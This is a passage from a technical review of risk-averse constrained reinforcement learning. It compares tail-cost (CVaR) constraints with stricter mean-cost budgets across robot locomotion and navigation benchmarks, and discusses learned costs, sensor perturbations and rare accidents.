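HalfCheetah is the best example of controlling the tail while keeping most of the return. OQ-SAC reduced the CVaR from 581 to zero there and earned 9% less return than PPO-Lagrangian. On Hopper, OQ-SAC's return was 25% below SAC-Lagrangian's, but it varied so much between seeds that the size of the loss is uncertain. SAC-Lagrangian was already tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d, so those tasks had no tail problem to solve.

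Even the HalfCheetah result may be largely due to bad baseline runs. SAC-Lagrangian's return varied between seeds by nearly as much as its average. For the same algorithm and library, after the same million steps, OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* lists a return of 2,834 and a mean cost of zero, which implies that the tail cost was also zero. Versions of OQ-SAC without the tail penalty or without the optimistic actions were tail-safe too. The locomotion results are therefore good evidence that safe tails are achievable on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that they require OQ-SAC.

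The navigation half of the table is a weak test of whether agents can control tail cost while maintaining return, because they earned so little return. No agent earned more than 7, whereas unconstrained TRPO earns 25.6 on PointGoal2 and 30.6 on PointButton1 in OmniSafe's on-policy results. These tasks remain hard even with longer training. After ten million steps, OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost close to the budget on both tasks, but earned only 4.6 on PointGoal2 and 6.9 on PointButton1.

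Better combinations of return and cost exist, though. In the same benchmark, a version of TRPO that ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit earned returns of 8.6 on PointGoal2 and 9.5 on PointButton1, with an episode cost of exactly 25. Both returns are higher than any agent in the table earned on those tasks, but this method only helps if someone can switch the robot off safely.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

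Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast by looking at individual episodes. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies 200 times each and measured how often an episode stayed within budget and how much reward those safe episodes earned. On HalfCheetah every episode was safe, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d 99.5% were safe, with a median of 2,962. Safe episodes on PointGoal2 earned almost nothing. On PointButton1 some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

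This explanation is close to circular. A policy with a CVaR within budget at α = 0.1 must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget, and if its average return is also high, most of those episodes must earn reward. Having frequent safe, high-return episodes is therefore nearly the same as controlling the tail while maintaining return. The measurement is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of failure. On PointGoal2 the agent had no safe way of doing the task, while on PointButton1 it sometimes did the task safely, but not reliably.

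The tail was safe in all of the locomotion tasks and none of the navigation tasks, which makes it harder to establish why the two groups differ. A plausible reason is that speed limits present the same problem in every episode. A robot that has learned to run just below the limit can repeat this with little variation, whereas a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards each time.

Tetteh and Fleming varied the difficulty of PointGoal1 by changing the number of hazards. They used one seed for each setting and kept the safety weight at 0.06.

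| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The tail grew with the number of hazards, except in the run with two, and return collapsed at sixteen. The two-hazard run appears to have failed in training. Its robot earned nothing and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.

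No setting was tail-safe, but the objective penalized hazards only lightly. At a weight of 0.06, spending 100 steps in hazards counts about as much as losing 6 units of reward. The returns of about 27 match those of unconstrained agents on the standard task. The test therefore mostly shows how much cost a lightly constrained robot incurs as hazards become denser. Finding out when the tail stops being controllable would require testing a range of weights at each hazard count.

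The eight-hazard row, the standard PointGoal1 layout, is more encouraging than its CVaR suggests. The agent's safe episodes earned slightly more reward than its average episode, so on about a third of layouts even an agent that did little to avoid hazards could do the whole task within budget. At sixteen hazards, however, unsafe episodes earned about twice as much as safe ones.

### ORAC

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues had already reported much better navigation results with ORAC in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. ORAC adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC and, unlike OQ-SAC, keeps an adjustable safety weight.

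The first test used a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short route passes a spot where a guard may stand. Taking that route costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is present, and the agent can't see which. The long route always costs 4. The cost limit is 5, with α = 0.05.

If the guard is present 10% of the time, the short route costs 3.8 on average, which is less than the long route. Tightening a limit on average cost therefore can't rule out the short route without also ruling out the long one. A tail constraint does rule out the short route, because its worst 5% of trips cost 20. Few experiments in this literature separate the effect of tail weighting from the effect of strictness this clearly.

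SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all ten seeds. WCSAC learned the long route in only 30% of seeds and otherwise got stuck without reaching the goal. ORAC learned it in 80%. With the guard present 15% of the time, the success rates were 60% for WCSAC and 100% for ORAC. The tail constraint changed the agent's choice of route as intended, but it made training fail much more often unless the agent had extra help exploring.

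McCarthy and colleagues then trained each agent for five million steps with ten seeds on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, using 400-step episodes and a budget of 10. The number after each method's name is the α used in training, and each cell gives return, mean cost, CVaR at α = 0.5 and CVaR at α = 0.25.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 / 15.5 / 25.4 / 31.0 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 29.4 / 36.1 |
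| WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 / 11.9 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 / 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 / 12.4 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 / 13.2 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 8.3 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 7.2 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 8.7 / 12.7 |

ORAC's results are the strongest so far for controlling the tail on random layouts while keeping most of the return. On PointGoal1, ORAC with α = 0.25 reduced the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes by 68% compared with SAC-Lagrangian and lost only 7% of the return. The figures also imply that the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of at most about 18, or 1.8 times the budget. On PointButton1, ORAC met the constraint at α = 0.5 with 5% less return than SAC-Lagrangian. At α = 0.25, it lost 23% of the return and still exceeded the budget.

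SAC-Lagrangian failed to meet its limit on average cost on both tasks, so some of the improvement comes from enforcing a constraint at all. Optimistic exploration seems to have contributed little here, since in most cells ORAC and WCSAC differ by less than the variation between seeds.

Changing WCSAC itself made a larger difference. McCarthy and colleagues found that the usual quantile version exceeded the tail budget on both tasks, with CVaRs of 14.3 and 25.8 at α = 0.5. They replaced it with a version based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR, which is easier to train on because it is an ordinary average for any fixed threshold ν. An outer loop then searches for the ν that maximizes reward minus ten times any excess over the limit. This lowered the CVaRs to 9.0 and 13.0 and reduced the return by 3% and 10%.

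ORAC's success on PointButton1 is fragile. McCarthy and colleagues tried four other levels of optimism on that task, with four seeds each, and all four exceeded the budget. With the chosen settings, CVaR averaged 9.6 with a spread of 3.5 across seeds, so some of the ten policies were probably still over budget. ORAC would therefore probably have failed this task under Tetteh and Fleming's rule that every seed must pass.

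In CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use, controlling the tail hurt task performance much more. The agent had to keep rooms near a target temperature through random power cuts while reducing demand on the grid. At α = 0.05, WCSAC and ORAC both kept the tail cost within the limit of 720, while SAC-Lagrangian's reached 861. But their penalties for electricity demand were more than twice SAC-Lagrangian's.

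### Why the results disagree

The table sets the earlier successes beside the four constraint families that failed on PointGoal1.

| Study | Layout | Budget per episode | α | What moves the safety weight | Training steps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | One fixed hazard | 15 in 1,000 steps | 0.1 | Critic's prediction | 3 million | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Random, PointGoal1 | 25 in 1,000 steps | 0.5 | Critic's prediction | 4.5 million | 10 |
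| McCarthy and colleagues | Random, PointGoal1 | 10 in 400 steps | 0.5 and 0.25 | Critic's prediction | 5 million | 10 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | Random, PointGoal1 | 25 in 1,000 steps | 0.1 | Mostly measured costs, where adjustable | Up to 1 million | 1 |

The fixed layout probably accounts for most of the 2021 success, since the robot had to learn its way around only one hazard. The two later successes used random layouts, so a fixed layout can't explain them. But the 2022 agent's return was 40% lower than with the same quantile critic at α = 1, so it didn't control the tail while maintaining return.

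The budgets are similar as a share of episode length, at 1.5% to 2.5% of steps. But McCarthy and colleagues also made each simulation step cover more time, as *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) did to speed up training. A robot can then cross a hazard in fewer steps and at a lower cost. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 35 in 400 of these longer steps, more than unconstrained agents earn in 1,000 ordinary ones. The modified task therefore offers more reward for the same cost.

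The choice of α also matters, because controlling the worst half or quarter of episodes is easier than controlling the worst tenth. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ORAC's worst tenth can have averaged at most 1.8 times its budget, while the constraint families in Tetteh and Fleming's study never fell below about five times theirs.

The rule for setting the safety weight may also matter. Keswani and colleagues based the weight on measured costs so that errors in the critic's predictions would not affect it, but Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail from only ten episodes at a time, which gives a very noisy estimate at α = 0.1.

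Training length is the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement. OmniSafe trained its off-policy algorithms for three million steps on PointGoal1 because they need longer to make accurate predictions on such random tasks. Its SAC-Lagrangian agents had a return of 21.5 and a mean cost of 19.2. After one million steps, Tetteh and Fleming's runs of the same algorithm had a return of 25.4 and a mean cost of 48. In OmniSafe's results, CPO's return was 20.5 after ten million steps, seven times its return in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment.

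More computation on the same experience doesn't seem to substitute for more experience. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of updates per step for their baseline algorithms, the agents earned more reward but did not meet their constraints any better. OmniSafe reports no tail costs, and an agent with a mean cost of 19.2 could have a CVaR of up to 192 at α = 0.1. Nobody has shown an agent that earns a useful return on the standard PointGoal1 task while keeping its worst tenth of episodes safe, but the runs that failed to produce one were too short to show that it is impossible.

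## Whether tail weighting causes the reduction

A tail constraint also limits average cost more strictly, so it may reduce violations through this stricter limit rather than through its extra weight on erratic behaviour. If a lower budget for average cost reduced violations just as much at the same return, developers could keep their ordinary safety critics and change only the budget.

### How low the mean budget has to be

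Because costs are never negative, the worst share α of episodes can't contribute more than the whole of the mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du\;\le\;\frac1\alpha\int_{0}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

Any policy that meets a mean budget of αd therefore also meets a tail constraint with budget d. For d = 25, the mean budget is 12.5 at α = 0.5 and 2.5 at α = 0.1. Keswani and colleagues prove the same bound and give the distribution that reaches the bound, in which a share α of episodes has all the cost and the rest have none.

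The guarantee is often much stricter than necessary. A robot with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode has a CVaR of 20 at any α, so it meets the tail constraint, but its mean cost is eight times a mean budget of 2.5. The mean budget that would just satisfy the tail constraint lies between αd and d, depending on how much costs vary.

Keswani and colleagues use the bound to argue for tail constraints. Suppose the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ. If the predicted CVaR is within the budget d, the true CVaR is at most d + δ/√α. If only the predicted mean is within the budget, the true CVaR can be as high as (d + δ)/α. With d = 25, α = 0.1 and δ = 1, these limits are 28 and 260. But this comparison gives both agents the same budget, which makes the CVaR constraint stricter. If the mean budget is reduced to αd, the second limit falls to d + δ/α, or 35. Nearly all of the apparent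 advantage therefore came from the stricter constraint, and the remaining gap comes from how errors in the critic affect the two estimates.

They also prove that the safety weight never rises more slowly when it follows the CVaR of recent episode costs than when it follows their mean. This is true, but a lower mean budget has the same effect. Writing W for the list of recent costs,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-d=\mathrm{mean}[W]-\big(d-(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[W]-\mathrm{mean}[W])\big).$$

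For example, with a budget of 25, if recent costs have a mean of 30 and a CVaR of 50, the safety weight changes as it would under a mean budget of 5. A tail constraint therefore affects the safety weight in the same way as a mean constraint whose budget shrinks as costs spread out. Any further effect must come from the penalty on individual actions.

### The 2021 results again

The bound helps reinterpret the fixed-layout experiment that Yang and colleagues used to introduce WCSAC. The ratio in the last column can be at most 10.

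| Agent | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 21.7 | 56.5 | 2.6 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 3.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 9.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 7.5 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 9.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 10.2 |

(The last ratio is above 10 only because of rounding.)

For both SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC with α = 0.1, the tail cost was as high as it could be for the agent's mean cost, which is the mean divided by α. WCSAC's tail cost was 90% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, and so was its mean cost. The budget d was 15, so any agent with a mean cost below αd = 1.5, such as 1.4, would have passed the tail test however it was trained.

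The same is true at the other risk levels. For every constrained agent, the average cost of the worst half of episodes is twice the mean, to within rounding, which implies that at least half of its episodes had almost no cost. For policies like these, a limit of 15 on the worst half is equivalent to a limit of 7.5 on the mean, and a limit of 15 on the worst 90% is equivalent to a mean limit of 13.5. The training signal came from a Gaussian critic instead of measured episode costs, but in the final test, the limits on the three WCSAC agents were equivalent to three different limits on the mean.

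Most of the improvement also came at a setting where tail weighting could not have had much influence. Switching from SAC-Lagrangian to WCSAC with α = 0.9, which is almost risk-neutral, accounts for 87% of the total fall in worst-tenth cost.

None of this rules out an effect of tail weighting. The ratio is 10 for any policy that incurs costs in at most a tenth of its episodes, so it is the same for a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten and a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one out of a hundred. CVaR at α = 0.01 would distinguish the two, but with 300 test episodes it would be calculated from only three episodes.

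A falling ratio of tail cost to mean cost would be better evidence that tail weighting causes the reduction, and some later results show one. When Yang and colleagues lowered α with the Gaussian critic on PointGoal1 in 2022, worst-half cost fell far more than mean cost. In ORAC's navigation results, the ratio rose. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, ORAC with α = 0.25 reduced mean cost by 75% and the cost of the worst quarter of episodes by 68%. This rise isn't evidence against tail weighting, because the ratio tends to increase as agents become safer and more of their episodes have no cost.

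### When a lower mean budget is not enough

The two kinds of constraint give different results when one policy has a lower average cost and the other has a narrower range of costs. WCSAC's Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 adds 1.755 standard deviations to the mean cost. With a tail budget of 25, two policies might compare as follows.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Predicted CVaR | Tail budget of 25 | Mean budget of 7.5 |
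|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 7 | 12 | 28.1 | Fails | Passes |
| Steady | 12 | 5 | 20.8 | Passes | Fails |

A mean budget must be at least 12 to allow the steady policy, and any such budget also allows the erratic one. The disagreement doesn't depend on the Gaussian formula. A policy that incurs a cost of 28 in a quarter of episodes and zero in the rest has almost exactly the erratic policy's mean and standard deviation, and its true CVaR is 28. A policy that incurs a cost of 7 or 17 with equal probability matches the steady policy's mean and standard deviation, and its true CVaR is 17.

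The guarded maze in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers this kind of choice, and the tail constraint did lead some agents to take the long, predictable route. WCSAC often took neither route, which the paper attributes to the agent overestimating the cost of the long one and so exploring too cautiously. Tail weighting can therefore fail in practice even on a task that suits it.

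The Gaussian formula can also rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, and another has a cost of 20 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest. The second is never worse, but its mean and standard deviation are both 10, so its predicted CVaR is 27.6. It therefore fails a budget of 25, while the first policy passes. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, which introduced SDAC and uses the same formula, acknowledges that such a constraint may reduce uncertainty instead of risk.

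### Removing the tail penalty

Tetteh and Fleming tested tail weighting most directly, by removing it from their own method, OQ-SAC. Their mean-cost variant penalizes each action by the average of all 16 predicted cost quantiles instead of the top four, and keeps the same critics, optimistic exploration and fixed safety weight. A second variant keeps the tail penalty but drops the optimistic actions. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

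| Version | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 ± 46 | 0 | 877 ± 556 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mean-cost penalty | 2,948 ± 28 | 0 | 1,246 ± 398 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| No optimistic actions | 2,908 ± 32 | 0 | 1,162 ± 398 | 5.4 ± 7.1 |

The mean-cost variant was tail-safe on every seed of both tasks, with no loss of return. Its average return on Hopper was higher, but the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. The HalfCheetah returns are not strictly comparable because the full method trained for half as many steps as the two variants.

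Switching to the mean with the safety weight unchanged also makes the penalty smaller, because the mean of all the quantiles can't exceed the average of the top four. The agents therefore stayed tail-safe with less tail weighting and a weaker penalty. This is strong evidence that tail weighting was unnecessary on these two tasks.

The experiment provides little evidence about harder tasks, because the safety weights were so large that almost any version of the penalty would have worked. HalfCheetah earned about 2.9 units of reward per step, and the weight was 25, so the penalty for one step above the speed limit cancelled the reward from eight or nine steps. When agents can avoid nearly all cost by running slightly slower, no tail of high costs remains to be weighted. Tetteh and Fleming also tried seven safety weights on HalfCheetah with the full method, and several kept tail costs safe with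 returns near 2,900.

The high-cost episodes on HalfCheetah reflected a failure to meet the mean constraint. In 200 episodes of one SAC-Lagrangian policy, 85 had a cost above 250, so the average cost was above 106, more than four times the budget. Enforcing the mean constraint alone would have removed most of those episodes. On PointButton1, only six of 200 episodes had a cost above 250, and the costs were more evenly spread. Tail weighting has more room to help on a task like that, but Tetteh and Fleming ran the ablation only on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

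### Training ordinary agents on lower budgets

Tetteh and Fleming also trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with mean budgets of 25, 10 and 5, then tested whether the CVaR at α = 0.1 was within the original budget of 25. They used one seed per setting. The table shows the highest return among the policies that passed this test, and the training budget that produced it.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | OQ-SAC, three seeds |
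|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,693 (budget 10) | None tail-safe | 2,868 |
| Hopper | 1,000 (budget 5) | 1,319 (budget 5) | 877 |

Lower mean budgets produced safe tails in three of the four cases, though every budget was above 2.5, the level at which the bound guarantees a safe tail. A mean cost of 10 could in principle go with a CVaR of 100, but the guarantee requires a much lower budget than the agents in those three cases needed.

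On Hopper, both ordinary agents earned more reward than OQ-SAC. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian earned 41% less, so controlling the tail with a lower budget may sacrifice a lot of reward. A penalty on the mean doesn't inherently require that sacrifice, though, because the mean-cost variant of OQ-SAC earned 2,948 there with zero cost. There was only one seed, so SAC-Lagrangian may just have had a poor run.

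Lowering the cost budget is only useful if the algorithm can meet it. PPO-Lagrangian did not meet even the original budget on HalfCheetah, where its mean cost in the main experiment was 548 against a budget of 25.

### Changing α while keeping the critic

Comparisons between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian often change the type of critic as well as the risk level. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by running their own method, SL-SAC, with the same quantile critic at α = 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At α = 1, the method constrains the mean.

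Average cost fell as α fell, and returns stayed competitive at every setting. At α = 1, cost was often near or above the budget of 25. Keswani and colleagues conclude that smaller values of α make the agent safer without making it too conservative.

This is good evidence that α affects behaviour, but it doesn't show why. The plots show only average cost and return, and a stricter mean limit would also lower average cost. An agent with a mean budget of 25 should stay near 25 if that increases its reward, so its higher cost doesn't indicate a failure to control the tail. In SL-SAC, α affects both the penalty on actions and the update to the safety weight, and its effect through the weight is equivalent to lowering the mean budget. An extra run at α = 1 with a lower budget, such as 12.5, would have been a much more informative comparison.

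The SDAC paper reports a similar test on four Safety Gym tasks (Goal and Button, each with the Point and Car robots), using five seeds. At α = 1, SDAC's costs settled almost exactly at the limit on three tasks and exceeded it on CarButton. At α = 0.25, its costs were within the limit on all four, and the next-best algorithm had on average 1.78 times as many violations. SDAC also earned more reward on CarButton than any other method. This test also did not include a mean-constrained agent with a lower budget.

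In the same experiments, WCSAC's cost rates barely changed with α. According to the paper, this is because WCSAC constrains an average of CVaRs predicted from individual states instead of the risk of the whole episode.

Suppose a robot always has a cost of 40 on half of all layouts and no cost on the other half, and can tell at the start which kind it faces. WCSAC's critic correctly predicts 40 or 0 with no uncertainty, so its predictions are the same at every α. They average 20, which is within a budget of 25, even though the worst tenth of episodes cost 40. SDAC's constraint also counts the variation between layouts. The mean and standard deviation of episode cost are both 20, so at α = 0.25 SDAC's formula gives 45, which exceeds the budget. If most of the variation in cost comes from layouts the robot can recognise, lowering α in WCSAC may have very little effect.

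### The case for tail weighting

The best argument for tail constraints is that they adjust the safety margin to how much the cost varies in each situation. Under WCSAC's formula with α = 0.1 and a budget of 25, an action's predicted mean cost can be up to 25 if the cost is perfectly predictable, about 16 if its standard deviation is 5, and about 7.5 if its standard deviation is 10. (These figures ignore discounting.) A fixed mean budget of 7.5 would be needlessly strict where costs are predictable and too lenient where their standard deviation exceeds 10.

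With a tail constraint, the developer also doesn't have to guess the right mean budget. Tetteh and Fleming found their tail-safe SAC-Lagrangian policies by training at three budgets and then testing each policy. The best budget differed between the two tasks, so a developer would have to repeat that search on a new task.

Researchers in process control face the same problem. They tighten constraints by a margin called a backoff. According to *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), large backoffs ensure the constraint is met but reduce performance, while small ones may not be safe enough.

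The margin can, however, be calculated rather than guessed. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) starts with the gap between a constraint's average value and the quantile it needs to control, then uses root-finding to scale that gap until the estimated probability of satisfying the constraints just reaches the target. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour with a constraint on an expected sum, adding slack to preserve the required safety level up to a chosen time. A developer could likewise lower a mean budget automatically until the measured CVaR reached 25.

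Tail constraints also require guesswork in choosing α and perhaps in setting a further margin for the critic's errors. Keswani and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the tail constraint would require lowering the budget by δ/√α. They used the full budget in their experiments, partly because nobody can calculate δ without knowing the true cost distribution.

Automatic tuning can't replace a tail penalty's ability to treat actions differently in the same state. Lowering the mean-cost budget changes the weight on cost everywhere, whereas a tail penalty can make a risky shortcut less attractive than a predictable detour. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests included penalties based on mean cost and on tail cost, but neither kind made the tail of the cost distribution safe, so the results don't show whether the tail penalty's selectivity helps.

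### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the effect of tail weighting from that of a stricter constraint, researchers would need to compare policies with the same return and about the same mean cost. If they match only return, the tail-constrained agent may have fewer violations just because its average cost is lower.

The closest match in Tetteh and Fleming's results is on PointGoal2, where SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 55 and a CVaR of 475, while OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 58 and a CVaR of 358. Tail weighting should produce this pattern, a CVaR 25% lower at a slightly higher mean. But the CVaRs varied between seeds by 111 and 51 respectively, each algorithm had only three seeds, and the algorithms differ in several other ways. SAC-Lagrangian also earned no reward on this task, so the returns are not usefully matched.

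A better experiment would use one algorithm with the same quantile critic for all agents. Some would train at α = 1 with mean budgets of 25, 15, 10, 5 and 2.5, and others at α = 0.1 with a tail budget of 25. The task should offer a choice between routes whose cost is low on average but varies widely and routes whose cost is higher but steadier. It should also be easy enough that agents can earn a good return within the budget. Varying the penalty and the safety weight separately would also help, because only the penalty can make agents favour actions whose cost varies less.

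Each final policy should run for about 1,000 episodes, so that the worst tenth contains 100 of them. Researchers could then compare each tail-constrained policy with mean-constrained policies that have nearly the same return and mean cost, keeping the results for each seed separate. If the CVaRs are also about the same, strictness explains the reduction. If the tail-constrained policies consistently have lower CVaRs, tail weighting has an effect beyond strictness.

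With ten seeds, the six basic settings would take 60 training runs per task, about a third as many as Hou and colleagues used to compare seven methods. Each run on PointGoal1 would probably need at least three million steps.

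## Known hazards, dense cost labels and resets in the test environments

Most of the experiments so far share three conditions. The designer knows what is dangerous and writes an exact cost for it. Costs occur often enough for a critic to learn their distribution. The simulator resets after every episode, so a violation does no damage. Worst-case critics may still work where one of these conditions fails, but the benchmark results alone can't establish that.

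### Exact costs

A tail constraint limits only the cost the designer defined. In Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator calculates that cost without error, and the robot's lidar detects where the hazards are.

If the cost function leaves out a danger, no choice of α can make up for it. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost for touching shelves but not for driving over cables. The CVaR of its cost can be zero at every α even if it damages a cable in every episode. Tightening the constraint might make things worse, since the robot could drive over more cables to stay farther from the shelves.

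False alarms make the measured cost too high. If a sensor wrongly reports a hazard on 1% of steps, it adds an average of 10 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode. The number of false alarms varies between episodes and averages about 15.5 in the worst tenth (α = 0.1). A perfectly safe robot would therefore use up 40% of a budget of 25 if the budget limits mean cost, but 62% if it limits the average over the worst tenth of episodes.

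In many applications, though, designers can measure what they want to limit, such as a motor's temperature, a vehicle's speed or a gripper's force, and they know what the limit is. The velocity tasks are a fair model of these problems because their constraint is a speed limit.

### Learning the cost from examples

When nobody can specify the cost function, an agent can try to learn it from human judgements or demonstrations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the budget as unknown. They have to be learned together because a budget of 25 is meaningful only if we know what one unit of cost represents.

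*TraCeS* (2025) learns a cost for each step from labels that only accept or reject whole episodes, which is less information than the benchmarks provide. In simulated robot tasks, it needed far fewer labelled episodes than a simpler baseline that also started with no knowledge of the cost. On many tasks, it balanced reward and safety competitively with a method that had partial knowledge of the cost.

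Labels that only accept or reject an episode suit a limit on the exceedance rate better than a tail constraint. If the true budget is 25, episodes with costs of 30 and 300 are both rejected. CVaR depends on the difference between those costs, which the labels don't contain. The learned cost might still recover it, for example if the robot in the second episode spent ten times as long in the same hazard, but then the tail estimate depends on the assumptions built into the cost model about how cost accumulates.

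The best evidence that learned costs can work comes from *OSIL* (2026), which learns from stored episodes, some of them marked as behaviour to avoid. Its cost model recovered the true cost function in most of the environments tested. It also still worked when some of the episodes marked as bad did not have a high cost.

Other results are much worse. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares five methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, including its own, SafeQIL. On PointGoal1, unconstrained SAC had a cost of 51, by the paper's pessimistic estimate. Four of the five methods had higher costs, from 63 to 78. SafeQIL reduced the cost to 37, but its return was 3.4, compared with 27.3 for SAC.

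On CarButton1, all five methods had negative returns, and one had a higher cost than SAC. They did better on PointCircle2, where their costs ranged from 6 to 185, compared with 397 for SAC. The boundaries in that task are fixed, which probably makes them easier to infer than randomly placed hazards.

These results show that the exact cost signal is a large advantage on the tasks where the worst-case methods reported their gains. An agent trained on a badly learned cost can be less safe than one with no constraint. The results don't show how WCSAC would perform with a learned cost, because none of the five methods uses a worst-case critic.

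### Errors in what the agent observes

The cost can be exact even when the agent's observations are wrong. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding small errors to the observations of some agents in trained teams, either at random or chosen to cause violations. The designers had written all the costs by hand. In a locomotion task, the cost was 1 when the robot came too close to a moving obstacle. In a driving task, it rose as the predicted time to a collision fell.

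The main results come from a task in which six agents control two robotic hands that turn objects. The cost was 1 on every step in which one finger moved beyond a set range. The experiments compared WCMASAC, a multi-agent version of WCSAC, with three other algorithms. HASAC-Lag is WCMASAC's closest counterpart with an expected-cost constraint, and MAPPO-Lag and MACPO are multi-agent relatives of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

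The table gives the average episode cost without errors, the range when one, two or three agents had random errors, and the highest cost that targeted errors caused.

| Algorithm | Constraint | No errors | Random errors | Targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCMASAC | Tail | 7.2 | 8.1–8.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | Mean | 26.9 | 34.5–46.9 | 50.1 |
| MAPPO-Lag | Mean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| MACPO | Mean | 66.1 | 95.8–128.8 | 129.8 |

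WCMASAC was much safer than HASAC-Lag, and random errors raised its cost by at most 22%, compared with 74% for HASAC-Lag. This is encouraging for worst-case critics, but MAPPO-Lag had no cost under random errors, so robustness on this task did not require a tail constraint.

Targeted errors more than tripled WCMASAC's cost without reducing its return, so an operator who monitored only the return would not have noticed the increase. A CVaR constraint covers the worst outcomes under the conditions the agent trained in. Deliberately corrupting the agent's sensors changes those conditions, so the worst outcomes from training are then a poor guide to what the agent will do.

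### Events too rare to learn from

A critic can learn the tail of the cost distribution only if training produces examples of it. Hou and colleagues note that rare events leave critics with little data on some states and actions. In Safety Gym, by contrast, an untrained robot soon drives into a hazard, and each step there gives the critic another example.

Suppose an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode. The 2021 WCSAC runs lasted 3,000 full-length episodes. The probability that the accident never happens in such a run is

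$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{3000}\approx 0.74.$$

In about three runs out of four, the critic would have no examples of the accident. Replacing a Gaussian critic with a quantile critic wouldn't help, because neither can infer the cost of an accident from data that doesn't include one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the accident, the agent would need about 30,000 episodes, or 30 million steps.

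Even perfect knowledge of the distribution would not solve the problem at the usual values of α. Suppose the accident happens once in 10,000 episodes, or about every 100 days for a robot that runs 100 episodes a day. It has a cost of 1,000, the maximum for a 1,000-step episode, and no other episode has any cost. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is then only 1, well within a budget of 25. A tail constraint would reject this policy only if α were below 0.004, far smaller than any value in the WCSAC experiments.

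Yang and colleagues designed their method to limit a cost that accumulates over an episode. They contrast this with work on catastrophic events, where the signal is only whether a catastrophe happened, and argue that an accumulated cost gives designers more freedom to specify which behaviours are better or worse.

### Using near misses as the cost

When accidents are rare, the usual approach is to penalise a more common event that tends to precede them. A car may come too close to other vehicles thousands of times for every collision, and those near misses can provide the dense labels needed to train a critic.

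In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to reach a goal in a ten-metre square with eight cylindrical obstacles, four of them in random positions. Every step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and the episode ended as a collision at 0.4 metres. Their method, VIA, combines TD3 with a quantile critic and a tail constraint at α = 0.1 with a budget of 10.

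The baselines were also rebuilt on TD3. One of them, RCPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when average cost is too high. The table's last column gives the share of states that passed a safety check after training.

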